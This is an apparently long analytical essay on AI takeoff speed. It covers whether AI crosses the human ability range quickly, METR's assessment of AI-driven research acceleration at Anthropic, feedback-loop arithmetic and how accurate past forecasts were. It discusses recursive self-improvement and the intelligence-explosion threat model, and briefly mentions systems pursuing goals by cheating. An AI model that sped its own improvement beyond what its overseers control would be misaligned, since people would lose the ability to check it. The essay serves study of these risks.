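In 2023, the reader who compared GPT-2 to a chimp also judged that GPT-4, released four years after GPT-2, was above the village idiot. On those assumptions, the scale implied Einstein-level AI within about a year, but a year after GPT-4's release, the best new model was barely ahead of it.

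By late 2026 the result depends on which model takes the village idiot's place:

| Village idiot | Months since GPT-2 | Months to the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 15 | 78 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 49 | 44 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 63 | 30 |
| o1 (September 2024) | 67 | 26 |

With GPT-4, the two stretches are almost equal, which contradicts the diagram. With Yudkowsky's preferred models, the first is two to two and a half times as long as the second. The diagram also makes the first stretch longer, but by a much larger ratio, since it puts the village idiot and Einstein side by side. Progress also sped up in 2024, so the second stretch would have taken longer at the earlier pace.

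The evidence fits the scale better under Yudkowsky's own comparison, which is with the whole history of AI. Thirty months is about 3% of the time since 1950. But for most of those decades AI had few researchers and very weak computers, and companies have probably spent more on it since GPT-4o than everyone had spent before. Those thirty months may therefore account for much more than 3% of the work done on AI.

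These starting points are also open to dispute. The 2023 reader could not imagine anyone talking to both GPT-4 and a village idiot and concluding that the latter was smarter. Others replied that GPT-4 was far below the village idiot at most things he uses his brain for, such as making long plans while steering a body through a complicated world. If the village idiot's level means matching the worst professionals without supervision, AI had not reached it in many jobs by 2025, and for those jobs the crossing has barely begun. The endpoint is also uncertain, because Alpöge guided Claude to the proof, and Einstein is famous for finding new theories rather than settling old conjectures. A stricter standard for Einstein's level would make the crossing longer than 30 months.

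### What survives of the scale

The claim that abilities can go far beyond those of the best humans has held up. Chess programs passed the highest human rating and kept improving by hundreds of points, and AI has now solved mathematical problems that no one who tried had been able to solve. These are separate skills, though, so they don't show how far a mind could surpass Einstein at everything.

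The evidence fits the claim about development effort less well. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, or roughly 300-fold between GPT-4o and the proof. General capability scores imply a far larger increase. From June 2024 to November 2026, the record on Epoch AI's index rose from about 130 to 174. If ten times as much training compute adds 9 points, that 44-point gain would have required nearly 80,000 times as much compute without better algorithms. The two estimates are too far apart for either to deserve much trust, but even a 300-fold increase is a lot of effort for a distance that was supposed to be tiny.

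A defender of the scale argued in 2025 that it was right about how alike AI models would be. The best model of the time, GPT-5, and a weaker one such as Meta's Llama 4 had broadly similar designs and differed in what they called "tweaks and special sauce", much as Einstein's brain differs from the village idiot's. This seems a fair description of the designs, but it is little guide to the effort involved, because companies with enormous budgets took years to find those tweaks.

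The same defender drew the bolder conclusion that the chips, energy and time used to train the best models of 2025 would be enough to train a superintelligence if people knew how. Developers have since matched GPT-4 with far fewer resources than OpenAI used to build it, which is weak evidence for this view. But matching an old model with fewer resources is much easier than surpassing every human with the resources used in 2025, which nobody has done.

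### Knowledge in place of intelligence

AI may be moving through the human range slowly because language models have been making up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge. Performance depends on both, so a model that has read most of what people have written can compete with experts who are cleverer than it is. But each further gain in knowledge helps less than a gain in intelligence would. The distance between the village idiot and Einstein could still be small for an AI that became more intelligent rather than more knowledgeable.

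If this is right, models should do worst where prior knowledge is least useful, and should need many more examples than people to learn something new. People do seem to learn more than programs from their first thousand games of chess or Go. But programs can easily play many games against themselves, so developers have had little reason to make them learn from few games. Game-playing networks are also tiny. By one very rough estimate, they are about a hundredth the size of language models, which are a tenth to a hundredth the size of a human brain. A network that small would need many examples even if its learning method were as good as the brain's.

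The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In July, as this explanation predicts, leading models didn't get better with practice at an obscure board game, but by October several did. The Riemann proof fits the explanation better, because Alpöge found "an astounding amount of mathematics" in it, and few people could know so many fields in such depth. However, he was most amazed by Claude's suggestion for how to carry an old argument into a new setting, which looks more like insight than recall.

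Supporters of the explanation can answer that the models have also learned many procedures for solving problems. But if knowing how to solve new problems counts as knowledge, it is hard to say what intelligence would add. The person who proposed the explanation admitted this difficulty and wondered whether intelligence might just be that kind of knowledge.

### Imitating people

A second explanation is that the human range is narrow, but AI took a long time to cross it because of its training data. The first and largest part of training teaches a language model to predict human text, which takes it from nothing to something like an ordinary person in months. Developers can easily collect examples of ordinary thinking from the internet, but examples of brilliant thinking are scarce, so progress slows once the model has learned to imitate average people.

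This predicts a fast rise followed by a slowdown near human level, but imitation plainly didn't set a ceiling. A critic objected in 2025 that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing at least as fast as before, and the objection has become stronger since. General capability scores have risen about twice as fast among reasoning models as among earlier ones, and AI went from olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months.

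The explanation can be repaired by adding reinforcement learning, which reasoning models use as well as imitation. Reinforcement learning should speed up progress where computers can check answers and leave it slow elsewhere. That roughly matches the gap between mathematics and work that needs judgement, although scores on freelance projects also rose quickly. But the original explanation described reinforcement learning as less efficient and less general than imitation, which was much too pessimistic, at least in mathematics.

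Its author had a better reply, which distinguished a single training run from a series of them. A single run takes a model from random output to roughly human level very quickly. Each advance after that needs new research, so it takes years. The old scenario assumed that one run would continue from random output through human level to superintelligence. Something like this has happened in chess. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero went from random moves to outplaying the strongest conventional program in about four hours, by playing itself. But finding a method that could do this took half a century of research, and most people who ask how long AI takes to cross the human range care about the research time.

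### A wide human range

The simplest explanation is that the distance between the village idiot and Einstein really is large. People with similar brains can differ greatly in what they achieve, so AI has to improve a great deal to get from one end of the human range to the other. In that case, AI should take a long time to move through the range whatever method is used, even if it never imitates people. Many models should also fall in the middle, better than most people but worse than the best.

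Early chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to champion. They worked by searching through moves, without a vast store of knowledge or human games to copy, so neither of those can explain the pace of their progress. Language models later spent at least two years between the level of ordinary people and that of the best mathematicians.

Differences in how fast resources grew help explain why mathematics took about five years and chess almost fifty, which a wide range alone would not. A range that needs a 300-fold increase in effective compute takes two and a half years to cross if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about 18 years if it grows by 38% a year, as it did in chess. This account fits the record up to 2026 better than the others do, but it is also rather easy to fit, because nobody measured the width of the range beforehand, and an estimate made after the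 crossing can always match how long it took.

### The wrong kind of AI

The last explanation is that current systems are not what the scale described, and that the real crossing is still to come. *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay by Steven Byrnes, defends something close to the old FOOM scenario, in which a small team with very little computing power suddenly reaches superintelligence. Most AI safety researchers now consider this extraordinarily unlikely or already refuted. One reader gave about a 3% chance to a version in which a small team reached superintelligence within two weeks on the equivalent of at most 32 advanced chips.

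Uneven abilities are a plausible reason why AI systems unlike humans would cross the range of human ability slowly. An AI's results at a task depend mostly on the parts it does best while it is far below human level, but the parts it does worst hold it back as it gets close. For years, chess programs spotted short combinations better than any grandmaster but could not win matches, because their long-term planning was poor. An AI built more like a brain would have weaknesses more like ours, and might pass through the whole range at once.

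This explanation is logically sound, since the rate at which language models improve can't refute a prediction about something else. But it becomes less convincing each time language models do something that only the other kind of AI was supposed to do. For example, many people said in 2024 that language models could not reason. Yudkowsky's response to the Riemann proof is also hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are the wrong systems to judge the prediction by. He thinks the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", and he compared the proof to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

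Supporters could make their view easier to test by stating in advance what today's kind of AI will never do. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a fellow researcher who did something like this. Less than a week after news of the proof, the researcher claimed that AI lacks real creativity because no AI has ever come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström considers this moving the goalposts, and he may be right about the motive, but the claim is still more useful than most because a specific achievement could prove it wrong.

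## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

People produced most of the AI progress measured so far, but predictions of a very fast takeoff are about a later period, when AI does much of the improving. That period would begin inside AI companies, so the most direct evidence about takeoff speed comes from there.

Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence about whether AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. More fundamentally, METR objected that Anthropic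 had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

Counting what researchers produce is not much easier. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in a July note for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The productivity gain is much smaller than the increase in code because research involves more than writing code, and because people write code that is less valuable when coding takes less effort.

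### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest outside look at one company's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

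METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) compares the pace with a year earlier, but METR's baseline is a 19-month period.

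The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how fast it was improving, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. A comment in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. If the true earlier rate was 20, the acceleration was about 1.45. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its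 own scores would be the better guide.

Part of the recent rise may also have been a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the scores of released models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no other change of pace. Scores from unreleased models make this much less plausible. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one fits METR's data quite well. A company can't get the same jump again from the same move to larger models, so on this reading the lasting acceleration is smaller.

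In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, a thread begun in 2024), a blogger makes the best case that the acceleration has little to do with AI doing research. The blogger points out that the industry's record scores began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic's acceleration could simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI's.

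Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's faster pace, which continued afterward, so a new training method can evidently sustain a doubled rate for some time. But the two explanations predict different future scores. If Anthropic has only caught up with an earlier change in training, its scores should continue along the new, steeper line, whereas if AI is driving the acceleration and each gain adds to the next, the line should keep getting steeper.

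### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence on the question and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the first gains in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation could be partly right. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

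AI's share of Anthropic's total progress is smaller than its 80% share of the acceleration. Suppose Anthropic used to gain one unit of capability a year and now gains two. AI is responsible for 80% of the extra unit, and people and other factors for the other 1.2 units. On these figures AI produces 40% of Anthropic's progress, which is short of Bostrom's crossover point. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

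Readers can't check the 80% figure and have to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, since a description of what makes AI research faster would be valuable to a rival.

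There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also publicly criticised the redactions, while acknowledging that it could lose access to companies in future as a result.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been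 more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Anthropic meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed this early warning threshold in July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

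### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Doubling the pace of AI progress would require AI to make researchers much more than twice as fast, because researchers are only one of several inputs to that progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, did this calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) the day after METR published the assessment.

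The doubling refers to the growth rate of effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain in effective compute between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase compute to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms. The definition gives developers about three months to adapt those algorithms.

Because training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose training compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. Doubling the total to four, while training compute still contributes one, means that algorithms have to contribute three. They must improve three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the old progress instead of half, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. In general:

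algorithm speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ algorithms' share of the old progress

Cotra gets a range of 2.5 to 3 this way, and widens it to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

The next step goes from algorithms to labour. Researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power as well as time. Cotra uses a simple economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, in which:

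algorithmic progress = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

If labour and experiment compute are equally important, the exponent on labour, a, is one half, so progress grows with the square root of labour. Without extra experiments, doubling progress then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. From this, Cotra gets a labour uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' work) of between 4 and 9.

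The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions. The first row of this table uses Cotra's model with an overall doubling, and the others change one assumption at a time:

| Overall speed-up from AI | Algorithms' share of old progress | Weight on labour | Algorithm speed-up | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 9 |
| 1.8 (80% of a doubling) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 1.4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
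| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3 | 27 |

The share of the annual gain that comes from algorithms is a particular problem, because Ho and colleagues could only estimate it as between under a fifth and nearly all. At the low end, the calculation gives a labour uplift of 36. That is hard to believe of systems that still need supervision, so there is reason to doubt either the low share or the doubling.

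Diminishing returns raise the required uplift further. The easiest improvements tend to come first, so research effort had to keep growing even to maintain the old pace, and companies met that need by hiring people and buying computers. Suppose effort had to grow by 20% a year to keep the old pace. At three times the pace, researchers get through three years' worth of ideas in one, so effort has to grow by 73% a year. Hiring and buying computers still add only 20%, and AI has to make up the difference. If labour has a weight of one half, an uplift that began at 9 must reach about 11 after three months and 19 after a year to hold the new pace.

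The 20% is invented, and Cotra gives no figure for it. After several months of faster progress, Cotra estimates that the uplift might now be about 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, with reading, thinking, typing and everything else ten times as fast. This is more than giving each researcher ten colleagues, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved an uplift of 10 by hiring any number of people.

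Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used the same measure earlier in 2026 to question a claim that Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt took this to mean that the company would be equally happy if it had no AI but its staff worked four hours for every hour that passed, and thought the claim very unlikely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. With equal weights, this would need a labour uplift of 1.7 to 2.6, so METR's findings are a large surprise on that view.

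Cotra notes that the estimate of 10 is close to the uplift of about 12 that some Anthropic staff report from internal models, but this agreement is weak support for the calculation. The 12 comes from informal Slack polls, which METR gave little weight because people had answered without much thought. Respondents may also mean that AI makes them 12 times as fast at the tasks they give it, which would speed up their work as a whole much less.

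### Computing power for experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that the computing power available for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this. If AI lets researchers think of and code more experiments, a company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to run them. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for the extra computing power would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to below 50%.

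Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt that weights labour at 0.55 and experiment compute at 0.45. With no extra experiment compute, tripling algorithmic progress requires a 7.4-fold labour uplift. If experiment compute grows in proportion to the uplift, a 3-fold uplift is enough. Labour then accounts for 55% of the speed-up. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's estimate.

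METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can run many more small experiments without scaling up its main training runs any faster. However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from purchase records, and Anthropic might have been unable to get enough chips.

Whether the extra experiments count as AI's contribution is partly a matter of definition, since Anthropic would have bought the computing power because AI had made its researchers faster. But takeoff speed depends heavily on whether AI can speed up progress on a fixed stock of computers. If every increase in research labour needs a matching increase in chips, the feedback is limited by how quickly factories and power stations can be built, as well as by how quickly software can be improved.

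### Is the feedback strong enough?

Sceptics of a fast takeoff mostly accept that AI helps with AI research. In March, Lambert (2026) argued in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement was real but would not produce a fast takeoff. Naam (2026) took the same position in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the feedback from better AI to further improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it was just to sustain itself.

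Naam argues mainly from diminishing returns. Companies have kept up the pace of progress by spending exponentially more on it, and as ideas get harder to find, they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cotra also accepts that ideas get harder to find, but argues that if progress doubled despite this, AI must already be helping a great deal.

A simple sum shows what a weak loop would do. Suppose a gain of 10 points in AI capability helps researchers enough to produce another 2 points, which produce another 0.4, and so on. The loop has a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself, and the total gain is 12.5 points. With a tenth of the strength, the total is 11.1. At a strength of 1, each gain would produce another just as large, and progress would continue without any outside help. Below that level:

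speed-up from feedback = 1 ÷ (1 − strength)

By this formula, a loop as weak as Naam estimates would speed up progress by 11% to 25%. If AI has made Anthropic 1.8 times as fast, the loop's strength is about 0.44, and it would need to be a little over twice as strong to sustain itself. If progress overall is 1.4 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, the strength is about 0.24, close to Naam's estimate. The real strength could be higher, because the formula assumes the feedback has had time to have its full effect, or lower, if part of the acceleration is temporary.

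Naam also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. That argument is weaker now, because METR's findings, published six weeks later, contain such signs for at least one company. Naam had allowed for this possibility, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and had asked for better data.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings raised Davidson's estimate of the first stage a lot, because a moderate rise in capability had apparently brought a large rise in labour. They raised his estimate of the third stage only a little.

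Computing power could hold research back at the second stage. Davidson notes that some economists expect extra labour to make almost no difference if computing power doesn't grow faster as well. A doubling caused by labour alone would refute that view, though less conclusively if Tadepalli's objection is correct. Davidson still thinks it plausible that computing power will become a serious limit later, when AI can supply far more ideas than anyone can test. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, which a company can't do more often without more chips.

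METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. That is evidence against a limit arriving very soon, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and the finding looks only a year ahead. Developers can also work around a chip shortage by finding algorithms that make experiments require less computing power.

Davidson concludes that METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Even without that acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The two differ mainly over whether the feedback from AI improving AI outpaces diminishing returns, and one measured doubling is not enough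 evidence to tell.

### Choosing what to improve

Another objection is that AI research may be harder to automate than programming or mathematics, because researchers have to decide what counts as an improvement. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, discusses this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One critic, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague ideas into goals that a system can pursue without cheating, and making the data for them.

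Patel replies that AI research has plenty of goals that a computer can score. For example, developers can directly measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. They could also test how quickly a model masters a new video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Methods that succeed on narrow tests are often useful elsewhere. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation, and reasoning models were first developed on school mathematics and simple programming.

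These examples show that researchers can make general progress by improving narrow scores. They are weaker evidence that AI could choose which scores to improve. In 2026, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, which supports Wu. People could keep choosing the goals while AI does the rest, but the speed of the process would then depend partly on how fast those people work.

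On data, Patel cites a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in the first part of training than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do both without expertise in other fields, so an AI that can do their job could probably improve data too. But this applies only to the first part of training. Reinforcement learning for law or medicine may still need experts to write tasks and judge the answers.

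### How long each loop takes

Even strong feedback takes time, because developers have to train and test each new model before it can help build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of each round of feedback the generation time, and finds that it largely determines how an intelligence explosion would unfold. Growth could reach infinity on a definite date only if the generation time fell rapidly towards zero. The paper therefore concludes that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

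Growth can still be faster than exponential when the generation time is fixed. Suppose each generation takes three months, and AI becomes 2 times as capable in the first, 4 times in the second, 8 in the third and 16 in the fourth. After a year it is 1,024 times as capable, and the yearly growth continues to increase, but it never becomes infinite. If each generation took a year instead, the same gain would take four years. More efficient algorithms could reduce the generation time by shortening training runs, though companies have often used such savings to train larger models instead.

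## How accurate were earlier forecasts of AI progress?

Since 2021, several groups have made numerical forecasts of AI progress for fixed dates, and many of those dates have passed. Most of the forecasters expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did, though some were too optimistic about other things. Nobody can yet check forecasts of how an intelligence explosion would unfold.

### The MATH contest

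In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, the collection of competition problems that his research group had recently released. Between 60 and 70 people made forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy. The first deadline was 30 June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
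|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust version (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. They had expected the MATH record of 6.9% to nearly double, but it rose more than sevenfold. Google published the new record, set by its Minerva model, on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7% and the forecast would have looked too optimistic.

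Later scores confirmed that the forecasts were too low. The median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high. Nine months before that date, OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a subset of the problems.

The prizes were small, averaging about $20 per person for each question, so some people may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be higher than the score actually reached in June 2022.

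Forecasts improved the following year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, graded predictions for June 2023, including his own. His median was slightly too high on MATH, where the record reached 69.6%, and slightly too low on MMLU. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far off on MMLU. In his published reasoning, Steinhardt had named most of the sources of improvement in advance, though he forgot that larger models would train on more data. Careful people could predict AI progress a year ahead, at least just after a big surprise.

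### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and climate or superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on four AI results that came true:

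| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the true result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The combined evidence in the experts' favour is much closer to a single one of these ratios than to their product, about 65 to 1, because all four questions depend largely on how fast language models improve. Multiplying the ratios would be valid only if the questions were independent.

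Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Those methods did well because many questions were about unlikely disasters, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly. Superforecasters' habitual caution works on such questions but fails when a benchmark score jumps from 7% to 50%. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% by 2024, because they had not foreseen Minerva.

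The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as machines actually did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost about half as much as it did.

### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued about takeoff speed for years, and in late 2021 they looked for a disagreement they could soon test. Christiano (2022) reported in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

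They staked credibility instead of money, and measured it in bits:

Yudkowsky's gain = log2(his probability for what happened ÷ Christiano's)

If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log2(16 ÷ 8), or one bit, which would double his weight relative to Christiano's for a reader who had trusted them equally. If no AI did, Christiano would gain log2(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit. His gain would be smaller because both men thought gold unlikely, so its absence would be weak evidence about whose forecasts to trust.

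Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed it. Christiano had written in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He reasoned that a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and social conditions limit takeoff more than the slow, smooth growth of machine learning does. He had also said that a gold medal without solving the hardest problem would change his estimates somewhat less, and the winning models did not solve the hardest problem, the sixth.

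The bet is better evidence that Christiano expected AI progress too late than that he expected it to be too smooth. An AI had come within a point of gold in 2024, so the gold medal came earlier than he expected but wasn't a sudden jump. Christiano also pointed out that he had never worked on automated theorem proving, and that the field had no trend to extend and had attracted little investment. His view of takeoff predicts smooth progress in crowded fields, so a surprise in theorem proving is weak evidence against it.

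Some other forecasts from the time were more accurate than either man's. One reader of the post guessed 30%. A play-money market on the same question stood at 58% until another reader bet it down to 40%, although markets with so few traders are not very reliable.

### One year ahead

The AI 2025 survey asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had heard of it through the newsletter or social media posts of AI Digest, which ran it. They were unusually bullish, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

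| Quantity | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
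| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than those for 2022. Measured on the S-shaped curve that the ECI assumes, models made about half the predicted progress on SWE-bench Verified and nearly twice that predicted on Cybench, so the two largest misses on benchmarks were in opposite directions. The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because the median forecast was well below the eventual score before OpenAI announced its o3 model and somewhat above it afterwards.

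The most striking error was on revenue, which forecasters underestimated by a factor of 1.9. Part of this came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters simply multiplied the figure they were given, they expected revenue to grow 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct figure gives about $22 billion, so the out-of-date figure would account for roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8 times in a single year.

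Forecasters were also overconfident about revenue. Some had given ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is about right, but on revenue only 58% did.

### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* made dozens of checkable predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared them with events. Both men worked on the scenario, so they were marking their own work. They expressed the results as a pace multiplier, which is 1 if the world kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. For a milestone that the world has reached, this amounts to:

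pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time it took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, leading companies reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so its valuation rose at about 0.33 times the scenario's pace (2 ÷ 6).

Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the different kinds of prediction and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but they thought this was a worse guide. In July 2026 they added that newer data pointed to about 75% by their preferred method too. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, including the one that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use.

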